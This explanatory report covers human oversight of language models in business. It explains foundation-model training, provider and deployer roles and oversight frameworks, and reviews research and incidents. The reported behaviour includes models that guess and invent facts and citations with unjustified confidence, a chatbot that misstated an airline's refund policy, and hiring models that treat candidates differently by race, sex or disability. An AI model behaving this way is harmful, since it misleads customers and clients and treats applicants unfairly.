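# Human oversight of language models in business, and the risks of the foundation models behind them

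## What is a foundation model, and what counts as human oversight?

A language model is a computer system trained to continue text by producing words that are likely to come next. Businesses use this one ability to draft letters, summarise contracts, sort complaints and answer questions. The models also produce false statements, treat groups of people differently and sometimes expose personal data, so lawmakers, regulators and the suppliers of the models tell businesses to keep a person checking the output. This checking is called human oversight. Its best-known form, in which a person approves each output before it takes effect, is called "human in the loop". What that person can see and correct depends a good deal on how developers make the models and how other firms then resell them.

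### From raw text to a product

Developers begin by collecting text from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out some of the harmful material. In the next stage, pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. A training algorithm compares that prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Researchers call this self-supervision, because the correct answer is already in the text and nobody has to label it by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a large part of the reason most companies rent a model instead.

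A working group of US government advisers explained in the National AI Advisory Committee's *FAQs on Foundation Models and Generative AI* (2023) that developers want a pre-trained model to learn relations among tokens rather than memorise text, and that the model is not a database. When a customer asks about a warranty, the model therefore composes an answer. It can look up the warranty documents only if somebody has connected it to them.

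A pre-trained model does not reliably do what a user asks. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers correct this in post-training. They train the model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), and they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the others (reinforcement learning from human feedback). For mathematics and code, they can reward correct answers, which software can check. Post-training changes the model's tendencies, but it does not put written rules inside the model that an auditor could later look up.

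A firm then turns the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. The firm that builds the product may not be the one that trained the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a common commercial example, a customer service chatbot that one company designs using another company's model.

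### Foundation models, providers and deployers

The term "foundation model" comes from a large group of researchers at Stanford University. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) defined it as any model trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, since the same method works on images and other data, and "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that these models are unfinished. They chose "foundation" because a foundation is incomplete until other people build on it, and because the word raises questions of stability and safety. They said they could not tell whether these models were a trustworthy foundation.

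Generative AI is a looser, more commercial term for AI that produces text, images, code or other content, usually based on a foundation model. In *Fragile Foundations* (2025), Anne Washington, a researcher at Duke University, likens foundation models to infrastructure, describing them as running in the background of products that everybody uses and few people examine.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, gives different legal duties to providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines both terms. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (the Act's near-equivalent of a foundation model), or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. The Act's deployer is the customer, such as a bank or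 a furniture shop, although software engineers use "deploying" to mean releasing a product.

### What is different from older software

An older kind of program might estimate how likely each customer is to cancel a subscription. It gives one number per customer, and the company learns some months later whether that number was accurate. A language model that writes to those customers can produce practically any sentence. *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (Patro, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) calls this a difference in "degree of freedom in output", meaning how many values in the output can vary independently for a given input. The figure is fixed and low for a classifier. For a program that summarises by copying out key sentences, it depends on the length of the source. For a generative system, it is very high and nobody can state it beforehand.

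Their example is a passage about two contestants, one of whom, Amelia, "had a chance to claim the title". The copying program repeats that phrase. The generative summary changes it to a strong chance and adds "as expected". The passage supports neither change, but the sentence reads well. The example is invented and provides no measurements, but it shows that this kind of output takes longer to check than a number, because the reviewer has to compare the summary with the source.

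A model can also answer the same question differently each time it is asked. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one partly at random. A manager who tries a question once and gets a correct answer therefore can't be sure that the next customer who asks it will get a correct answer too.

The deployer usually cannot inspect the training data either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of how much developers disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque areas. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new indicators in 2025 and scored companies such as Alibaba and xAI for the first time. Companies choose how much to disclose, and their scores vary widely. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI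 is on the Decline* reports a score of 95 for IBM and an average of around 15 for the lowest group, so a buyer can, within limits, choose a more transparent developer.

Even when an error is known, it can be hard to tell whether the foundation model caused it. Washington recounts how Google's AI search recommended glue as a pizza ingredient, advice that a journalist traced to a single Reddit post that was then over ten years old. She takes this as a sign that foundation models are fragile. That may be right, but a search product can also fetch web pages while it composes an answer, so the post could have come from a live search rather than the model's training data. Outsiders have trouble telling which happened, and the two problems need different fixes.

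### One flaw, many products

Reliance on a few shared models has a further consequence, which Bommasani and colleagues call homogenisation. Any defect in a shared model can pass into every product that other firms build on it. By 2021 almost all leading language systems were adaptations of a handful of foundation models. Nobody has a list of the defects, because a model's abilities emerge from training rather than from a design. The Stanford group was worried that firms were building so widely on models they understood poorly.

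It is safer to say that every product is exposed to the flaws of its base model than that every product inherits them, since one vendor's filter may stop a bad answer that a rival's product lets through. The same dependence also spreads improvements, as the group acknowledged, so one repair by the developer can benefit thousands of products. Still, exposure is enough to matter for oversight. A reviewer in one company sees an isolated error where the developer, with a view across many customers, might see a pattern. A company that buys a second AI product to check the first may also be buying one that runs on the same model.

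A worked example shows who can do what. Suppose that an online furniture retailer buys a support assistant from a software vendor, and the vendor licenses the model from the developer that trained it. Under the AI Act the developer and the vendor are both providers, of the model and of the assistant respectively, and the retailer is the deployer. The exact split depends on the contracts, but a typical one looks like this:

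| Company | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, its own test results, the weights | The training, the weights, the date on which an old version goes out of service |
| Vendor | Its instructions to the model, its filters, conversations across its customers | Instructions, filters, the documents that the model draws on, the choice of model |
| Retailer | Its help pages, its own customers' conversations and complaints | Its help pages, the settings that the vendor offers, whether staff approve replies |

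Suppose a retailer's assistant tells a customer that she has sixty days to return a sofa, when the policy is thirty. Only the retailer is well placed to notice, because only the retailer knows its policy. But it cannot tell whether the error came from the training data, the vendor's instructions or an old help page. It can correct the help page, complain to the vendor, or have staff read each reply. Some developers release their model's weights for anyone to download, which gives a vendor more room to adjust the model, though the weights alone do not reveal what text it was trained on. In most arrangements of this kind, one company knows the model and a different one knows how it is being used. This is much of the case for oversight by the deployer.

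### What counts as oversight

In practice, the job of checking a model's output often falls to its users. Suppliers of chat products warn that the system can make mistakes and advise users to check important information, which, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, blurs the line between user and overseer. A warning under a text box does not meet the stricter definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. A group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers developed this definition after a seminar in Germany in 2025.

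"Deliberate" means that the organisation assigns oversight to named people, trains them and gives them a place in its structure. Several people often share the work, because no one person sees everything. They monitor the system by checking its behaviour and outputs against some standard, and they intervene by doing anything from correcting one output to shutting the system down. Oversight is effective if it makes harm rarer and less severe.

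Monitoring and intervention can each fail separately. To monitor, a person needs the relevant information, has to notice it and has to interpret it correctly. An employee who sees the assistant's reply about the sofa but not the returns policy lacks the relevant information. To intervene, the person needs authority, skill, some willingness and an available action. An employee with a quota of chats to clear may spot the error and still leave it uncorrected. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, so the company has an illusion of control and the employee takes the blame.

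They separate at least three layers of oversight, and the furniture retailer could have all of them:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs. A support agent reads a drafted reply and changes sixty days to thirty before the customer sees it.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns. The head of customer service goes through a month of conversations, finds that the wrong answers cluster around returns, and has the vendor change the assistant's instructions.
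- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual obligations. The privacy officer discovers that the vendor keeps transcripts for longer than the contract allows and suspends the service until it stops.

One person can hold several of these roles, as will often happen in a small firm. Dividing them between people can leave gaps in responsibility, as the group found when it applied its framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

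The framework was designed for high-risk decisions, which limits its use as a guide for ordinary offices. Trials on four cases (hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis) showed that people could use it to find gaps in their arrangements, but did not measure whether harm fell. Whether harm fell is the right test, but it is demanding because a company has to estimate what would have gone wrong without the reviewers, and a file of signed approvals does not provide that estimate.

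### In the loop, on the loop, or above it

Oversight also depends on the person's position in the process. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two positions by their causal role. With a human in the loop, the process yields no output until that person contributes. With a human on the loop, the process runs by default, and the person can stop or change it. If an assistant's reply waits until an employee clicks "send", the employee is in the loop. If the reply goes out after thirty seconds unless the employee stops it, the employee is on the loop, even though the screen could look almost identical.

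In a third arrangement, people are further removed from individual cases. Managers set objectives and limits beforehand (no refunds above €100, say, and no legal advice) and afterwards review only aggregate results, such as complaint rates. In Baum and Laux's scheme, this combines two varieties of being on the loop: anticipatory for the limits and asynchronous for the later review. Nobody can step in to help the individual customer with the sofa, so the review benefits only later customers. A delayed review can still protect individual customers if it happens before the system's output reaches them. For example, a manager who checks a night's worth of drafted emails before any are sent can still stop each one.

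*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) tends to treat the gate as the strictest form of oversight, reserving supervision on the loop for low-risk systems. Baum and Laux disagree. They argue that an employee who must approve every reply is part of the process that produces replies, and that routine approval is not supervision. On their account, proper oversight is always a form of being on the loop, but it also requires preparation and real power to intervene. Their argument is conceptual, and they offer no data on how reviewers behave. It also fits a little awkwardly with the real-time layer described above, where the support agent who corrects a draft may well be the person who has to send it. They answer that one person can hold both roles, but that combining them makes it harder to keep the critical distance an overseer needs.

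Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong answer, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

When the same employee must both send the replies and oversee them, Baum and Laux suggest placing an independent person at the systemic or compliance layer, or designing the software to flag disagreements between the employee's judgement and an outside benchmark. They expect either measure to reduce the conflict between the two roles but not remove it.

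## Why are language models said to need constant supervision?

Checking a model's output can use up the hours that the model saved, as Axios reported in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). The usual argument for spending those hours anyway has four premises:

1. Language models fabricate, which means that they produce false statements and present them as fact.
2. A fabrication reads as fluently as a true statement, so a reader gets no warning from the prose.
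3. The confidence that a model expresses is a poor guide to whether it is right.
4. The organisation that uses the output answers for it, because a model cannot pay damages or lose a licence.

Together, the four premises give some reason to think that a person should check everything, but none of them establishes that supervision must be constant. They also differ in strength. Courts and clients have left little doubt that the organisation is responsible for the result. The premise about fabrication is weaker, because rates have been falling so quickly that a figure from two years ago is of little use.

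### Facts that have no pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, was born in the autumn. The group explains such answers in two parts, one for each stage of training.

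In pre-training, the model learns the patterns of its training text. Large models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes because both follow patterns. But a person's birthday can't be predicted from their name or profession, so a model whose training text contained the date only once, such as in an obituary, or not at all, has no pattern to generalise from.

To make this precise, the group compares writing with the simpler task of sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half drawn at random from all the plausible false ones, and label each as valid or invalid. Any language model can do this job. One looks up the probability that the model assigns to a statement and labels the statement valid if that probability is above a threshold (one divided by the number of plausible false statements). Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts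 badly must also write badly:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is only 1/364. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up. Pre-training keeps δ small because a model with a large gap could improve its training score by scaling those probabilities up or down. That leaves the sorting error, which is large whenever true statements look just like false ones. The proof assumes that the training text has no errors. Real text contains many, and models repeat some of them, so real error rates may be higher.

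The group derives a rule of thumb that, for facts without a pattern, a pre-trained model's fabrication rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule goes back to Alan Turing's idea that if many items in a sample have appeared only once, many others probably have not appeared yet. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. A furniture shop's returns policy is much more like a birthday than a capital city, which is one reason for vendors to supply such facts to the model as documents.

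The rule fits invented references less well, and these are the fabrications that have most embarrassed businesses. Authors publicise their work, so a paper's title tends to appear on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies, and the rule would predict few mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the work, published in *Nature*. They suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles. That is plausible, and consistent with their theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but they don't test it.

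Some errors have a different cause and go away with better models. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes tokens instead of single letters. DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### Why models guess

A model that lacks a fact could output "I don't know", and developers try to encourage this in post-training, with partial success. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks that reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives it partial credit at best.

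Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer earns one point and any other response earns none, a guess earns 0.1 points on average. Over a thousand such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 100 points and makes about 900 false statements without penalty. It ranks above a model that always answers "I don't know", which scores zero.

If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 − 0.9L points on average, which is negative when L is more than one ninth. More generally, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above t.

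| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score of a guess with a 10% chance | Chance of being right above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | 0% |
| 1/9 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | −0.8 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −8.0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. They also want these penalties in the main benchmarks, since developers can ignore a separate test for fabrication.

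An accuracy score alone can hide how often a model gives false answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. On a leaderboard based on accuracy, the older model ranks two points higher, although it gives nearly three times as many false answers.

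Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and they put much of the responsibility on scoreboards. But developers choose what they optimise, and the newer model's results suggest that a developer can train for restraint even if the scoreboards don't change. The scoreboards have also begun to change. In the October version of its main index, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 5% of the weight to avoiding fabrication and 10% to accuracy on the same questions.

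OpenAI concludes that fabrication is not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. A question-and-answer database with a calculator would never fabricate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. It would also be a poor product, and most of the practical difficulty is in building a system between that one and one that always answers.

### How often it happens

Published rates vary widely, partly because testers count different things. Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test measures what a model can recall by asking difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. When the test launched, the best models scored only slightly above zero, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the firm had removed questions that had become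 too easy.

Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly. Subtracting its net score of 67 leaves about 12% wrong, and the other 9% or so are partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis calculates its "hallucination rate" by dividing the wrong answers by all the answers that were not fully correct, which for Fable 5.2 is about 12 out of 21, or more than half. A salesperson could therefore accurately say that the model gets about one question in eight wrong, or that it gives a wrong answer in more than half of the cases where its response is not fully correct.

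Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on that second measure, at 4%, so it must have answered fewer than 4% of all questions wrongly. But its net score is below Fable's, so it can have answered no more than about two thirds correctly. An insurer might reasonably prefer Carbon's blanks to Fable's extra answers, though a marketing agency might not. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, also has a rate of 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%, so a low rate does not prove that a model can answer many questions correctly.

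Better prompting can also reduce the rate of wrong answers. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models of late 2025 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They then tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and declines to answer if they disagree. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
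|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The group did not tune the models or equalise their costs, so the table is a bad basis for choosing between them. It does show the safeguard's drawbacks. Gemini 3 Pro lost ten correct answers in every hundred while avoiding nineteen wrong ones, and each question took three calls to the model instead of one.

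Access to search or a set of documents should help more, because the model can then copy a fact instead of recalling it, but it does not eliminate fabrication. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who measured fabrication rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. They counted an answer as a fabrication if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, a stricter standard than SimpleQA's. The measurements date from 2024, and the models behind such tools have improved a great deal since. Artificial Analysis still considers fabrication serious enough to penalize. In its version of a legal test by the software company Harvey, graders compare each finished document with the source files, and one material fabrication forfeits all credit.

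A model's error rate in a particular business may be higher or lower than in these tests. It may be lower in a furniture shop, because testers deliberately choose hard questions and most of the shop's customers ask easy ones. But the model may also get questions about the shop's returns policy wrong, and no benchmark includes those.

### Fluent and confident

The claim that fabrications read like truths follows fairly directly from how models learn. Clumsy sentences used to be a warning sign in machine-written text. Pre-training removes them because good grammar follows patterns, but it leaves factual errors such as wrong dates. When Kalai's group asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, Claude answered that it was a closed-end investment fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange, which sounds like an entry in a financial directory. ChatGPT and DeepSeek each gave a different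 answer, and all three were wrong.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect readers much. In an article on invented references in biomedical research, Fortune (2026) reports that experts are no less likely to be fooled. Axios mentions an AI reporter who lost a job over invented quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent, and a book on AI and truth in which *The New York Times* found several more invented quotations. These anecdotes are about people who got caught, so they show that experts can be fooled but not how often.

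Invented references are an important exception to the premise, because even when they look perfect on the page, a person or a program can look them up. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that compare citations with court records. Hicks notes that models also make arguments that hurt the client in ways that are hard to notice, and a lookup can't catch those.

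The best evidence on confidence again comes from the SimpleQA experiment. The researchers told each of the four models how much credit it would get for declining to answer, which is equivalent to telling it the penalty for an error. When the penalty was equivalent to three points or nine, all four models had negative scores, so each would have done better by declining every question. They answered as though they were more confident than their results justified.

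A model's confidence carries some information. The same models declined more often as the penalty rose. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, showed that the probabilities inside the model closely matched its accuracy after pre-training, but less closely after reinforcement learning. The two-answer safeguard works only because a model tends to be less consistent when it is wrong. A reviewer should give little weight to the word "definitely" in "the policy is definitely thirty days", and will learn more from software that asks the question twice and flags a disagreement.

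### What the business cases cost

The standard case on who is responsible for what a chatbot says is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt produced a screenshot of the chatbot's reply.

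The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The case is stronger evidence about liability than about language models, because the conversation took place in the month ChatGPT was released and Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of software it was using.

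In the next cases, the model's output passed through people before it reached the client. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that applies penalties to jobseekers. After the department published the review in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of and attributed it to a colleague. The book did not exist, nor did several other sources or a quotation attributed to a judge. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system. The firm maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood.

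In November 2025 *The Independent*, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, found at least four false citations in a health workforce plan for which the provincial government had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. Some credited real researchers with papers they had not written. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI for only a small number of citations, and again stood by its recommendations.

In June 2026, errors came to light in a KPMG report on how businesses can use AI. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text and false references, found that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. The text was also wrong about AI projects at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London, all of which disputed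 the descriptions. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but the *Financial Times* verified the errors, as The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* notes. The Decoder suspects careless use of AI search, since most of the citations were loose paraphrases.

KPMG withdrew the report, which had been online since October 2025. The report was marketing, so there was no client to refund, and the damage was to the firm's reputation. KPMG already had a rule requiring human oversight. A spokesperson said that it expects staff to follow its guidelines, "including human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources", according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. EY had withdrawn a report with apparently invented footnotes a month before KPMG did. In July GPTZero found more such footnotes in four reports by PwC Middle East, according to the OECD's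 *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026), an incident summary labelled as AI-generated.

In each of these cases, an outsider found the error. The cases are therefore poor evidence that having a person in the process is enough, and only moderate evidence that more checking would have helped. Errors that a firm's own staff catch before publication don't reach the newspapers, so nobody can tell from the scandals how often internal review succeeds. The cases do show that clients, courts and the public hold the organisation responsible, whichever tool produced the text.

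### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with fabricated material. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The best known is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in 2023. Two lawyers had filed a brief that cited at least six non-existent decisions. When the judge and the other side asked about them, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, in large part because they had stood by the fake cases when challenged.

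Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on fabricated content. An allegation by the other side isn't enough, and a fake citation that nobody noticed can't appear. Most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves, according to Hicks, so the total is weaker evidence about law firms than the headlines suggest. The collection also overrepresents the United States, where court records are easier to search.

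The number of cases per quarter is falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and doesn't regard fabricated citations as a major problem.

Some of the decline will probably disappear as he adds older decisions. The legal software vendor Vaquill counted 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October, and the database grew by 150 over the next six weeks. Only 117 cases so far are from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries must belong to earlier quarters. Judges also take weeks or months to rule on a filing. Still, the recent quarters would need many late additions to reverse the trend, and the use of AI in law has been rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used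 it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If the tools were fabricating less, one would expect roughly this combination of more use and fewer cases.

### The case against checking everything

Opponents of constant supervision can point to results that did not exist when most of the advice to supervise models was written. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, people with doctorates in the subject score 65%, and the leading models passed that score in 2024. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that, on tasks from 44 occupations, expert judges had rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a professional's in about 71% of comparisons. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. No manager reads every email that a competent employee sends, so opponents can fairly ask why a model with a better record should get closer attention. A reviewer may also do harm by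 changing a correct answer to a wrong one, and only experiments on reviewers can show how serious that risk is.

This objection seriously weakens the premise that models fabricate. Models still fabricate, but the argument for supervision requires them to do so often, and on many routine questions they no longer do. The objection also weakens the premise about confidence, at least for models such as Gemini 4 Carbon that mostly decline to answer when they don't know. It barely affects the premise about fluency, because the remaining fabrications read as well as the old ones did, and readers who see them less often may be less prepared for them. It does not affect the premise about liability, since Air Canada would have owed Moffatt the same money if its chatbot had answered all other questions correctly.

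An average score also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes. A tired consultant might misquote a railway's annual report, but is unlikely to invent a railway project and a source for it, as a model might. Small error rates also add up over a long document, so a model that is excellent by most standards can still give a client grounds for complaint. If each citation in a report has a 2% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, a report with 45 citations has about a 60% chance of containing at least one false citation.

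The remedy in that example is to look up 45 citations, a much smaller job than supervising everything the model writes. The argument for constant supervision is weakest here, because its premises only support checking the kinds of statement that models get wrong and that would be expensive to get wrong, and they don't specify who or what should do the checking. Companies can also deal with liability in other ways. An airline could have its chatbot show the policy page instead of describing it, or it could honour the occasional wrong answer. The money Air Canada had to pay Moffatt would have paid someone C$20 an hour to read chat transcripts for about a week. The publicity presumably cost the airline much more.

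## Where do biased responses come from, and can a reviewer see them?

A reviewer can look up a doubtful citation, but bias is harder to check because it usually shows only when responses are compared. Austria's employment agency released a chatbot that steered women towards cooking or nursing and men towards IT, according to Washington's report on foundation models. Nursing is a sensible suggestion for a woman who asks about careers, so a reviewer can spot the stereotype only by also seeing what the chatbot recommends to men.

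A language model is biased if it treats people differently because of their sex, race, disability or a similar characteristic when they don't differ in any way relevant to the decision. A single response sometimes shows this bias, for example when it contains a slur or an insulting generalisation, but a single decision about who gets an interview, a loan or a higher salary rarely does.

### What the training text contributes

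A pre-trained model learns from how often things occur in its training text, so people who write a lot, or whom others write about a lot, influence it more. Large collections of scraped data tend to reflect majority cultures, and material about other cultures often comes from outsiders. Washington cites a study of geotagged photographs, most of which came from tourists and other non-locals. A model may also describe an old unemployment law instead of the current one, because web pages about the old law have had more time to accumulate.

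Associations come from the same counting. In early models the word "professor" was closer to male words than to female ones, although universities had changed by then. Patro and colleagues show how such an association could get into an ordinary business document. Hungarian uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so an older, rule-based translation program would produce "He/She is a doctor". A modern system trained on large amounts of text tends to write "He is a doctor". Nothing in the English sentence shows that the system added the gender, so a reviewer who can't read the Hungarian has no reason to correct it.

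Taking the names off CVs doesn't solve the problem, because a college, a club or a turn of phrase can reveal the same information. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine models in which the prose of anonymised CVs still revealed applicants' identity, and other work in which dialect alone changed a model's decisions.

### What later training removes and what it leaves

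In post-training, people write example answers and rate the model's outputs. They have their own ideas of what a fair answer is, so this stage can correct associations the model learned earlier and also add new preferences.

Results across generations of models suggest that hiring bias has disappeared in some newer models and reversed in others. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models decide whether to call back applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back the White name more often, by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later either had no reliable gap or called back the Black name more often, by up to 3.01 points. The 2023 model also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most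 later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no measurable gap by race or sex.

Gao and colleagues think post-training explains the reversal. Their data are consistent with that explanation but don't test it, because they compared only finished models, and only one from 2023. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) provides a better test by comparing ten models before and after post-training. Its candidate profiles covered 177 occupations and explicitly stated each person's sex, race and disability. The percentages below are calculated from its published coefficients.

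| Compared with otherwise identical candidates | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women, against men | about 3% more likely to be chosen | about 13% more likely |
| Black candidates, against White | about 2% more likely | about 10% more likely |
| Disabled candidates, against non-disabled | about 3% less likely | about 8% less likely |

Post-training therefore seems to produce most of the advantage for women and Black candidates. The models already leaned slightly that way before post-training, so it doesn't seem to have reversed a preference for White men. The disability penalty remains, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the training examples contribute to it. In the safety data for Olmo 3, the one model family in their sample with fully open training data, examples that argue for the equal standing of disabled people are 34% rarer than similar examples about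 gender and 40% rarer than those about race. This evidence covers only one developer's examples and doesn't isolate the influence of the people who rate answers.

Before post-training, the models gave almost no weight to qualifications, so their choices were close to random. Post-training increased the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352% and the disability penalty by 152%. The penalty therefore grew in absolute terms but shrank relative to the weight the models gave to education and experience.

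### The deployer's own wording

A deployer cannot retrain the model, but it writes the instructions and the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that gendered wording in advertisements influenced who applied for jobs before employers used AI, so an advertisement can skew the pool of applicants before the model reads any CVs. The paper also cites later studies in which models trained on such text reproduced the pattern and sometimes amplified it.

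Telling a model to be fair does not reliably remove bias. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested were 14.46% more likely overall to hire women than otherwise identical men. With one of the prompts meant to reduce bias, a small older model, LLaMA 13B, was up to three times as likely to hire women.

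Newer models may be less sensitive to how instructions are worded. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, rephrased their hiring instructions in two ways and found no change in how five recent models treated Black and White names. But the candidate listed first of four gained 0.11 places on average, which is at least comparable to any effect of race or sex in the same rankings. Shuffling the list is an easy precaution, but a reviewer who sees only the final ranking would have no reason to think of it.

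### Audits that point in opposite directions

Most of this research is about hiring, which the EU AI Act classes as a high-risk use. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers send employers matching applications under different names. An early test on language models, a 2024 University of Washington audit, found that three models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. Those were embedding models, which measure how similar two texts are but don't generate text. Later audits of models that write answers produced very different results.

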